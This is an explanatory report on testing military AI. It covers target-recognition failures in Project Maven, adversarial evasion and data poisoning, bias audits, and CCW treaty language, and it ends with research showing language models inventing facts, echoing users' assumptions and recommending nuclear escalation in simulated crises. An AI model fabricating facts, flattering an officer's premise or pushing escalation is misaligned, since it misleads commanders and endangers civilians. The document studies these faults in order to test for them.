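Testers also need to decide what counts as one trial. Early Maven software assessed each frame of drone video separately, and Manson told Hendrix that its markings flickered as it detected an object in some frames but not others. Analysts found this so distracting that they stopped using the software. Such a system could score reasonably well if testers counted each frame as a trial. To expose the fault, they would need to score it by object and count only the objects it marked steadily for long enough to be useful.

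### What each kind of test can miss

Even a large number of independent trials covers only a small part of what a system may meet. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists factors such as wind, sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders and radio traffic, and estimates that they could combine in billions to trillions of ways. Just ten factors with eight settings each give more than a billion combinations. Testers can use combinatorial testing to cover every pair of settings in a few hundred tests at most, but those tests can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, wet leaves and a tarpaulin.

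So testers combine several methods. They usually begin in the laboratory by running the software on stored images with known answers. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for this, because software can score well on the images it was trained on and still do badly on new ones. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI under realistic conditions, adds an independent set that testers never share with developers. This set must include images both like and unlike the training data. If all the images come from the same few flights, software that has learned the details of those flights will score well even on a hidden set.

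A laboratory test of the recognition model alone also misses faults in the rest of the system. Engineers may compress the model to fit a drone's small computer, which can change its answers, so the manual calls for testers to consider this. Outdated records can also cause errors. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings about the Minab school strike said that the coordinates came from old intelligence that did not show the school. If they are right, a perfect score on recognising buildings would not have helped. To find the fault, testers would have had to put an outdated record into the system and see whether a person or the software caught it.

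Simulation lets testers run thousands of situations that are too rare, dangerous or expensive to stage. The most faithful simulations run the system's real software on artificial sensor data. That software may work properly only at normal speed, and testers then lose much of the advantage, since 2,995 six-hour missions would take a single computer about two years. Simulations also leave things out, so a system may behave differently in reality. Engineers call this difference the reality gap. It is a particular problem for software that learns, which may rely on details that the simulation's designers left out because a person would never notice them.

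Field trials reveal some of those details. Manson told Hendrix that when American engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to help drone boats recognise Chinese warships, spray on the lens sometimes interrupted the tracking. Trials can also show what happens when ordinary users run into routine problems. Manson recounts a case from Afghanistan in 2001 in which a targeting device's battery ran out while American troops were calling in a strike. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the troops. A trial that included a battery change could have revealed that fault.

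Field trials are slow and few, and a test range is simpler than a battlefield. It has no families fleeing along the road, and the "enemy" vehicles may be the same few wrecks used the year before. Good results there can easily lead a force to overestimate the system.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The trial numbers above apply only if testers draw their cases at random from the conditions of use. No number of random trials protects against an enemy who deliberately creates the conditions in which the software fails. If the software misses only 1 launcher in 1,000 on average but always misses those under a certain net, an enemy who finds this out will buy the net, and the miss rate will approach 100 per cent.

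American policy requires autonomous weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", and the Department of Defense's testing manual names several attacks to try. In evasion, the attacker disguises or alters what the sensor detects. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. Attackers can also query a system repeatedly to learn how it responds, or extract information from it. A team that plays the enemy should be free to change its methods after each round, since a real enemy would. A commander learns more from how much time and money the team needed to fool the system than from a simple pass.

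Cheap methods such as camouflage can be enough to defeat automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of targets because they were camouflaged. His estimate has no published test behind it, but his company builds such drones for the front line and has little reason to understate what they can do. Matviyuk thought automatic targeting worked well in large offensives against targets that were not hidden. A specification could include this limit, and a force could then use the system only for attacks on exposed vehicles.

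These tests miss whatever the team playing the enemy fails to think of. They also go out of date once the real enemy has seen the system at work, so a force has to repeat them.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift can sharply reduce a system's accuracy even without enemy action. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 Defense One article, describes a US Air Force experiment in which a target-recognition program did well when its sensor viewed the ground at a slant and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time.

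Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. That seems fair, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which change caused the poor performance. Testers who want to know what to repair should also change one thing at a time.

Project Maven ran into the same problem on a larger scale:

| System | Familiar or average conditions | Changed conditions |
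|---|---|---|
| Air Force experiment, described in 2021 | Performed well; no figure given | About 25% right with a new sensor, angle and number of missiles |
| Maven, figures published in 2024 | About 60% of tanks identified across several kinds of imagery | About 30% in snow |
| Maven models, from Manson's 2026 book | 70% success in Afghanistan | 30% in the Philippines |

The snow figures come from York, and the comparison between countries comes from *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. People stood out against the dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan, whereas in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. According to the review, the software also struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A person can recognize a tank without its turret, but software trained on intact tanks may have learned to depend on the turret.

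The Maven figures are better evidence that a score from one place does not carry over to another than of how well Maven works now. The models are several years old, and recognition software has improved since. By 2022 Maven was useful enough for an American headquarters to pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day, according to Kraus. Neither York nor Air Force Times gives the soldiers' own score in snow, so some of the drop may reflect harder pictures. Air Force Times repeated the numbers in 2026 but took them from the same 2024 Bloomberg report, so it does not confirm them separately.

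More recent accounts suggest that newer software makes errors that are harder to spot. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on an Air Force experiment in which AI tools quickly drafted many plans, but some had subtle faults, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Such a plan might work on a clear day. A tester who checked only whether it looked sensible would pass it, so the test has to compare the plan with the forecast.

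### Confident and wrong

Simpson worried more about the program's overconfidence than about its low score. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence.

A trained model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, because the score reflects how strongly an image matches patterns from the training data, and an unfamiliar image can match the wrong pattern strongly. To check the scores, testers take all the objects that the software identified with about 90 per cent confidence and count how many it got right. If it got about 90 per cent right, engineers call the system well calibrated at that level. Testers have to repeat the check in each set of conditions, because good calibration over farmland does not guarantee good calibration over snow.

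Overconfident scores weaken the two defences a force is most likely to rely on, a higher threshold and human review. Raising the threshold removes doubtful flags, but not errors that the software scores highly. A person who sees "90 per cent" beside a picture also has less reason to look twice, and tests of human reviewers have to measure this effect. The software gave the launcher in the village a score of 85 per cent. Without a calibration check in similar terrain, the analyst cannot know whether identifications with that score are correct 85 times in 100 or 25.

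### Can simulation predict complex systems?

Since live tests can cover so little, much of the case for fielding a complex system rests on simulation. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, thinks simulation cannot reliably test such systems. Its *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the states that discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), argued that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave.

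An automatic transcript of the resumed talks, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that several governments disagreed about how far to require simulation. Ukraine called evaluation through realistic simulations pivotal, provided that they reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Australia and Mexico also wanted the word "realistic" in the text. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only when necessary, since other methods might establish how a system will perform. Utrecht University's delegation proposed requiring representative test environments, with simulation as one way to provide them.

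The Pentagon's own testers give the objection considerable support. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems acknowledges that existing methods cannot validate a simulation for conditions where there are no live test data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Those are the conditions where a force would most like to rely on simulation. If nobody has flown the software over snow, a match between simulation and live tests over farmland is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate over snow.

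"Deterministic" is the wrong dividing line, though. A trained recognition model with frozen settings can be deterministic, giving the same answer to the same image every time, and still change its answer when a few pixels change. Simulating a simple system does not guarantee that it is safe, either. The Patriot's timing error at Dhahran was deterministic, and a simulation would have revealed it only if testers had let it run long enough.

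The objection is also weaker for some uses of simulation than for others. A simulated failure can help testers find a real one, however complex the system is. For example, if the software flags a simulated timber lorry in low sun, testers can park a real lorry in low sun and check whether the software flags that too. A long run of simulated successes is much weaker evidence, because it depends on the simulation being faithful in ways that nobody has fully checked. The Defense Science Board, in a passage that the guidebook quotes, recommended using simulation to explore thousands of cases and then live tests to confirm that the simulation matches reality at the extremes.

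Engineers can also reduce how much they need to predict by having a separate, much simpler program stop the munition when it leaves its area or its time runs out. Testers can simulate that program thoroughly even if they cannot do the same for the recognition software. This limits where and for how long the munition can make a mistake, but it does not protect the lorry driver inside the permitted area. Stop Killer Robots' objection holds for that part of the risk, and a force that lacks live evidence for a type of terrain should leave that terrain out of the specification.

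### Retesting after an update

Suppose the force does want to operate in snow. Engineers retrain the software on snowy images, and it now finds launchers there. They cannot assume it still works on farmland, because retraining can change the whole model, not just the part that deals with snow. Even training again on the same data may produce a model that behaves differently.

If nearly all the new images contain a launcher, the software may learn to treat snow itself as a sign of launchers. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls this error "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures without any because giraffes were so common in their training data. Testers should therefore include many images of snowy fields that contain only tractors.

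Strictly speaking, the 299 clean trials tested the old version and don't count toward the new one. American policy requires further testing when a weapon's software changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work, and some changes may require a new test of the whole system. Testers can automate much of this by rerunning stored cases, which engineers call regression testing. But if developers learn after each round which cases the software got wrong, they will gradually fit it to those cases, and its score will rise faster than its real performance. The Department of Defense's manual provides for adding to the independent data set over time, which helps if the additions stay hidden from developers.

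Testing this thoroughly can delay urgent repairs. The Department of Defense's directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, and the soldiers at Dhahran died before a finished repair reached them. A force cannot run 2,995 live trials for every weekly patch, but it can rerun the stored tests overnight, hold live trials for the conditions the patch was meant to change, and keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

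## Checking data and models for bias

Testing on farmland and snow shows where software fails, but the error rate for each landscape averages over everyone in it, so it doesn't show which people the software fails on. If the force now wants its software to mark fighters moving around the rocket launcher and count the civilians nearby, testers also have to check whether it makes more errors on some groups of people than on others.

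### How bias gets in

Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, trace bias to three sources: society, data processing and algorithm design, and use. SIPRI's 2025 report uses the same three. For an audit, it helps to split the second into data, labels and design choices, because each needs a different fix.

Accurate records can still carry bias from society. If two valleys shelter 50 fighters each, but a military force has flown drones over the first ten times as often, its files will show far more fighters in the first valley, all of them real. Software trained on those files will treat living in the first valley as a sign of being a fighter. Blanchard and Bruun describe the same problem in records of terrorist cells from regions where some communities were watched much more closely than others.

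The data may also leave out some places or people, or developers may treat one group as representative of all. If developers treat Western churches as typical civilian buildings, their software may not recognise a mud-brick mosque as protected. If they use male bodies to predict what a weapon does to people, the software will misjudge the harm to children and pregnant women.

Labels reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. SIPRI warns that when developers have little data on people with intellectual or sensory impairments, a system may interpret shouting or a lack of response as hostile. Suppose a deaf man keeps walking towards a checkpoint after soldiers call out to him, and a labeller tags video of him as a "threat". A system trained on that video may then treat other deaf people as threats.

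Design choices matter because engineers often cannot measure what they care about and instead choose a proxy, something measurable that tends to go with it. Bruun and Bo give the example of treating prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers also use them. Experts at a 2025 SIPRI workshop considered a loitering munition that searched for temporary command centres by their shape, layout and building materials. Whether a building is a command centre also depends on what people do there, and the experts warned that such a system could mistake local religious practice for enemy activity. Deleting sensitive details such as ethnicity does not solve the problem, because software can find the same pattern in a home village, a dialect or a phone contract.

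Finally, a system can become biased in use. A threat-detection tool trained on data from the countryside may misjudge people in a city. Some systems also learn from their users. If an analyst tends to accept flags on men from one neighborhood and reject flags on men from elsewhere, such a system will begin to flag more men from that neighborhood.

### Civilians marked as fighters, and civilians not noticed

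A biased system can mistake a civilian for a fighter or fail to detect the civilian at all. Proxies cause much of the first kind of harm, especially where fighters wear no uniform and a system has to infer who is a fighter from age, sex, dress or movement.

People made such inferences before AI. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on forces that assumed men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, describes American "signature strikes", in which drones attacked people whose behaviour matched a pattern, without substantial intelligence about who they were. Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, fears that engineers will program the same signatures into weapons. Acheson also cites reporting that the human check on Israel's Lavender system amounted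 to confirming that the target was male.

The second kind of harm is easier to overlook because it produces no false flag for anyone to question. Suppose the software detects 95 per cent of people on foot but only 10 per cent of people in wheelchairs. If the launcher is beside a rehabilitation clinic with 20 staff on foot and 40 patients in wheelchairs, the software will report about 23 people instead of 60, and the commander will use that number when weighing the attack.

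A force should set separate detection thresholds for software that counts civilians and software that marks fighters. The threshold should be low for counting civilians, where a false detection may make a commander too cautious, and high for marking fighters, where a false detection may get someone killed.

### The audit, step by step

Testers begin by documenting where and when each image originated, who appears in it, who labelled it and by what rule. This may be difficult for a force that buys its software, because companies guard their training data and many military systems build on general models that private firms trained for no particular country. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system whose training data they could not see, but it is unclear how many states take this position.

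Next, testers choose the groups and settings to compare. SIPRI lists gender, ethnicity, age, disability, class, language and culture among the groups, and suggests bringing in gender and cultural advisers who know the place where the force will operate. Combinations of traits matter too. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. A comparison by sex or skin colour alone would have shown a smaller gap.

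Nobody can test every combination, though. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups, people with and without a disability, and four settings make 320 combinations. Claiming an error rate below 1 per cent for each combination requires at least 299 error-free trials, or 95,680 trials in total. Testers therefore have to pick the combinations where they have most reason to expect problems.

Some behaviour is also too rare to test well. Participants at SIPRI's workshop discussed a munition that would hold fire when it detected arms raised above the head. They objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and datasets contain few surrenders of any kind. Volunteers can stage more, but they will not move like frightened people under fire.

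Collecting the missing data means more surveillance, because a force has to watch a local population more closely to represent it more accurately. Experts told SIPRI that representative data has this drawback. A force trying to treat a minority fairly could end up spying on it.

The third step is to measure each kind of error for each group. Here are invented results for 5,000 civilians:

| Civilians in the test | Number | Not noticed | Marked as fighters |
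|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 4 (0.2%) |
| Men aged 15 to 50 | 1,500 | 30 (2%) | 45 (3%) |
| Children and older men | 1,450 | 58 (4%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Wheelchair users of any age or sex | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0 |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 183 (3.7%) | 50 (1%) |

Men aged 15 to 50 make up 30 per cent of the civilians but 90 per cent of those wrongly marked as fighters, and the software overlooks most wheelchair users. The bottom row looks acceptable despite these errors. The zero in the last column is weak evidence, because 50 trials without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 6 per cent.

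Then testers look for the cause. Perhaps the training images included hardly any wheelchairs, or labellers tagged them as vehicles. An engineer may also have added a filter that discards anything shorter than a standing adult. Testers can distinguish between these causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, they can film the same volunteer standing, sitting on a kitchen chair and sitting in a wheelchair. If the software also misses the person on the kitchen chair, the filter is a more likely cause than the training images or labels. When the software marks men as fighters, testers can keep the man and the street the same and change only what he carries or wears.

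The correction depends on the cause. Adding images of wheelchair users will not help if a filter discards them, and removing the filter will not help if the people in them are labelled as vehicles. When engineers cannot find a repair, the force can narrow the specification, for example by ruling out use of the software's civilian count near hospitals.

The last step is to retest the software on people and places that the developers have not seen. The retest has to cover every group again, because a repair for one group can create errors for another. Software that learns to notice wheelchairs might start to count handcarts as people. Worse, software that learns to ignore rifles carried by hunters might also ignore those carried by fighters.

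### When measures of fairness conflict

The measures in the audit usually cannot all be equal for every group. Suppose there are two communities of 10,000 people each, one in the hills and one by the river. In both, the software flags 90 per cent of the fighters, and 80 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. The communities differ only in their base rates of fighters, which are 10 per cent in the hills and 2 per cent by the river.

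| | Hill community | River community |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,000 | 200 |
| Fighters flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Civilians | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Civilians flagged | 225 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | About 0.5% |

A hill civilian is more than five times as likely as a river civilian to be wrongly marked. Yet the software finds fighters equally well in both places, and an analyst can trust its flags equally in both. The result follows from rearranging the base-rate formula:

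**f = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − c) ÷ c] × d**

Here f is the false-positive rate, b the base rate, c the share of flags that are correct and d the share of fighters found. If two groups have the same c and d but different b, f must also differ, unless the software never flags a civilian.

Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a study of scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their result applies to scores such as "85 per cent likely to be a fighter". If the scores are well calibrated in each group, the average score for fighters and the average score for civilians can both match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Better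 engineering can shrink the gaps, but it cannot close all of them while the software makes mistakes and the base rates differ.

A force therefore has to decide which inequality it will accept. It could equalise the false-positive rates by loosening the threshold for the river community. If detection stayed at 90 per cent, the software would wrongly mark 245 river civilians instead of 45, only 42 per cent of the flags there would be correct, and civilians in the hills would be no safer. Alternatively, it could tighten the threshold in the hills. If that lowered the false-positive rate to the river community's level and cut detection to 60 per cent, the software would wrongly mark about 41 hill civilians instead of 225, but it would miss 300 more fighters.

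The second option still leaves the groups unequal on two measures, but the harm is to the force's military aims instead of to civilians. A maximum false-positive rate for every group is therefore a better requirement than equality between groups. Using separate thresholds to meet that maximum would mean sorting people by community, which is itself a form of profiling. A single strict threshold avoids this but misses more fighters everywhere.

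These calculations assume that someone knows how many fighters each community contains. If the force has mostly flown its drones over the hills, the 10 and 2 per cent figures may partly reflect where it looked for fighters.

### When the label is a guess

Whether an object is a rocket launcher doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and an inspection team can check by examining the wreck. But where combatants wear no uniform, the label "fighter" in the training data is often based on an analyst's inference from a man's age, associates, phone and movements, and nobody may ever have confirmed it.

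If testers take their correct answers from the same source, the test measures agreement with the analysts. Suppose analysts studied a valley and labelled 100 people as fighters. In fact 60 of them were, and the other 40 were migrant workers with prepaid phones. The analysts also missed 20 real fighters. Now compare two programs:

| | Correct flags, by the labels | Fighters found, by the labels | Correct flags, in reality | Fighters found, in reality |
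|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that copies the analysts exactly | 100% | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Program that flags every real fighter and nobody else | 75% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The test would reject the perfect program and approve the one that marks 40 civilians. Breaking the results down by group would not reveal the mistake either. The labels list those civilians as fighters, so the program that marks them appears to have no false positives among migrant workers. More trials would only make the testers more confident in the wrong result.

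The error can also compound. If the force attacks some of the 40 workers and records them as fighters killed, the dead cannot correct the record, and the next version of the software will be trained on more examples of the same mistake.

Testers can reduce the problem by asking labellers to record what they see, such as "carrying a rifle", and leaving the conclusion to someone with more context. Two teams can also label the same people without seeing each other's answers. Wide disagreement would show that the category is unreliable, but agreement would prove less, since both teams may have learned the same stereotype. The best check uses people whose status was later established, for instance through capture, a trial or a careful investigation of a strike. Such cases are scarce, and the people in them may differ from the others the software will classify.

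Checking whether the software detects people is much easier than checking whether it assesses them correctly as targets. Testers can have a known number of volunteers in wheelchairs cross a field and count how many the software detects. SIPRI's experts observed that target assessments become more vulnerable to bias as they depend more on human behaviour and characteristics. Part of the reason is that the labels for these assessments are less reliable.

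### "Unintended", "prevent" and "mitigate"

American and NATO principles include minimising "unintended bias", a phrase now also used in the CCW talks. Blanchard and Bruun trace the argument about the phrase to two meanings of "bias". In the neutral sense, a weapon built to attack one model of tank is biased on purpose, so a rule against bias needs the word "unintended" to exempt it. If bias means unfair treatment, "unintended" adds nothing and may suggest that intended unfairness is acceptable.

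Critics have proposed other terms. A draft from September 2024 referred to "unwanted" bias in data sets and to automation bias. *Whitepaper on algorithmic bias in (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2024) objected that these two categories do not cover every kind of bias. Stop Killer Robots prefers "algorithmic bias". Acheson raises the possibility that someone might deliberately program a weapon to target people who bear the markers of a certain identity, which the term "unintended" would exclude.

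The word "unintended" is also hard to audit, because an audit measures results rather than intentions. If testers tell a force that its software overlooks 70 per cent of wheelchair users and the force fields it unchanged, the bias is hard to call unintended. Under a rule limited to unintended bias, a state might even prefer not to test for it. "Unjustified differences in error rates between groups" would be clumsier but easier to test.

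The verbs used for addressing bias have also changed. In 2023 Mexico asked for measures to prevent algorithmic bias, not just mitigate it, but that year's expert report mentioned only reducing it. A later draft used "detect, correct or mitigate". According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the chair of the talks replaced this with "prevent and mitigate". The chair also dropped a specific mention of AI models so that states would consider bias elsewhere too. Under the resulting draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should take measures to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias", in data sets and elsewhere, "as much as possible".

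"Prevent" is more ambitious because it implies action before anyone is harmed. But nobody can prevent all bias, so the strength of the commitment depends mostly on how states interpret "as much as possible". Removing "detect" may matter more, because it was the only verb that clearly called for measurement. Without it, a state could hire a diverse development team, declare that it had taken preventive measures and never count errors by group.

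In the group's last week of talks, states were still arguing over how strong the clause should be. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine asked for "must" instead of "should", arguing that the precautions the law already requires include mitigating bias. Peru wanted "to the extent feasible" instead of "as much as possible", and Mozambique spoke only of mitigating the risks.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The final version probably kept the language on bias. The day before adoption, Peru welcomed the revised draft's provisions on unintentional bias and automation bias, according to the United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not include bias in its list of what the final version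 left out. This evidence is indirect because neither source quotes the adopted clause.

The two paragraphs on bias probably do not use the "must" that Ukraine wanted. Hours before adoption, Turkey gave examples of paragraphs that used the word, according to a UN transcript. By then the paragraph on legal reviews had moved from number 39 to 37, so the two on bias had probably moved from 41 and 42 to 39 and 40. Turkey's examples included neither of these, but it did not present them as a complete list.

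Other deletions could weaken bias checks more than the choice of verb does. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer refers to design and development, or to traceability and explainability. Much bias enters during design and development, and testers cannot document data without being able to trace it. Turkey also put on record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring anyone to share training data or source code.

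### Whether to use such systems against people

Stop Killer Robots argues that developers can mitigate bias but never eliminate it, and that biased systems would kill members of groups that already suffer discrimination. It gives this as a key reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published in December on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls for the same ban for the broader reason given in its title.

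SIPRI agrees that nobody can remove bias entirely, but it recommends limits on use rather than settling whether to ban AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Most of the experts it consulted would keep these weapons out of populated areas and use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. In practice, that would rule out attacks on people.

Bias cannot be eliminated from military AI, but that is not enough on its own to justify a ban, because it cannot be eliminated from soldiers either. Signature strikes, for example, relied on human assumptions about who looked like a fighter. Software is easier to test for bias, because testers can show it the same scene 1,000 times and change only a man's clothes, whereas an analyst would soon notice what was being tested. A military could give the same images to analysts and to the software, count the errors each makes for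 different groups of people, and use whichever does better.

Acheson replies that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. The clearest reason is that software can assess far more people. If analysts have time to assess 1,000 civilians and wrongly mark 3 per cent of them, they endanger 30 people. If software assesses 50,000 civilians with an error rate of 1 per cent, it endangers 500. Every copy of the software also repeats the same mistake. A fair comparison must therefore include the number of people wrongly marked in a whole campaign as well as the error rate.

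The case for measurement is strongest where testers can know the right answer. They can establish whether software notices wheelchair users better than tired analysts do, and if it does, refusing to use it to count civilians would lead to more deaths. But they usually cannot establish who was a fighter, so comparing software with analysts on that question may only show which agrees more closely with earlier guesses. With a decision-support system, someone can still look for other evidence about the person on the screen before an attack. An autonomous weapon that selects targets among people not in uniform acts on the guess alone. Until someone finds a way to check guesses about who is a fighter, the case for not using such weapons against people is stronger than the case for measurement.

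## Testing language models for errors and escalation

Armed forces also use AI for staff work. A language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes replies to questions or instructions. A staff officer can ask one to summarise the day's intelligence reports, draft plans for the commander, or rank colleagues' plans. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was testing five models for military planning by July 2023. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for military language models, describes the system COA-GPT, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to quickly draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff puts before a commander.

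### Faults that an image classifier does not have

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and testers compare it with the right one. A language model may write 30 sentences, one of which is false. It normally picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer when repeated. Testers often have no agreed right answer to compare its advice with.

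Suppose the rocket launcher beside the village is just across a disputed border, and the two governments are still talking. An officer gives a language model 20 intelligence reports and asks for a summary and a recommendation. The model may invent a fact, such as a second launcher that isn't in any of the reports. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that models invent facts particularly in long exchanges, and that they routinely sound confident.

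The advice may also change with the wording of the question. For *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) asked five models for written advice in a simulated crisis. The answers differed far more than changes in vocabulary or sentence structure would explain. They differed less when the models were asked how to respond to one specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses were reasonable.

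A model may adopt an officer's assumption. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models adjust their answers to what users believe. An officer who writes "explain why the enemy is about to attack" may therefore get an explanation instead of a warning that the reports do not support that assumption.

Finally, the model may recommend force when a calmer response would be enough. Researchers have studied this fault more than the others, usually by having models play national leaders in a crisis.

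### The first simulations and a comparison with experts

In the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, eight invented countries interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. In each run, one language model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

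The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a peaceful step to 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. With no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

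An average score measures such rare events poorly, because 30 peaceful steps cancel out one nuclear attack. The researchers therefore also counted violent and nuclear actions separately, and testers should do the same.

That simulation had no human players to compare with. For *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 107 national security experts in 21 teams play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams in the same game, 80 times for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on 8. With only 21 human teams, though, the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences.

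The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first of the game's two moves, but there was no clear pattern in the second. GPT-3.5, for instance, was more likely to let a new AI weapon fire automatically. The researchers said the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". Instructions that described every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. A staff that asks a model to argue both sides of a plan may therefore get little disagreement between them.

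### Payne's nuclear crises

These models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at once. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

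Each model played one side in 12 games and both sides in a 13th, which makes 14 appearances. The counts below follow from Payne's percentages.

| Appearances out of 14 | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use, or higher | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, or higher | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

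At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 per cent of the games. This widely quoted figure may overstate how often a model fired a weapon, because Payne's scale ranks strategic threats above tactical use. A side that jumped straight to a threat would count as having passed the tactical level even if it had fired nothing.

The two full nuclear wars under GPT-5.2 resulted from a rule in the game that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, whereas Gemini chose full war deliberately.

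Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline, and in every game with one. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have called the model restrained. But Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not explain the whole difference, because the games with deadlines also had different plots.

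The scale included eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. This finding is more relevant to staff work than the nuclear wars are, because a headquarters is more likely to ask a model for a list of options than to let it command an arsenal.

### Benchmarks from CSIS

A game shows how a crisis develops, but each move changes the next question, which makes models hard to compare. CSIS instead asked many models the same set of questions. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the other models tested. Models also often gave China and Russia less aggressive advice than they gave the United States and Britain.

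*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later test from CSIS and the company Scale AI, covers nuclear policy. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country that the model advised and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

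In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Across the models, the share recommending either was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised this share by at most about 8 percentage points.

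The United States received some of the more aggressive advice in the first benchmark and the least nuclear advice in the second. These results do not contradict each other, because the models and questions differ. But a force cannot assume that a bias found in one set of questions will have the same direction in its own. Jensen and colleagues add that some differences may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

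### Tests on newer models

Chupilkin ran the broadest test of newer models. Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, rating each scenario ten times. The average rating was about 21. The chance of winning affected the ratings most for 17 models, and civilian deaths affected them most for the other three.

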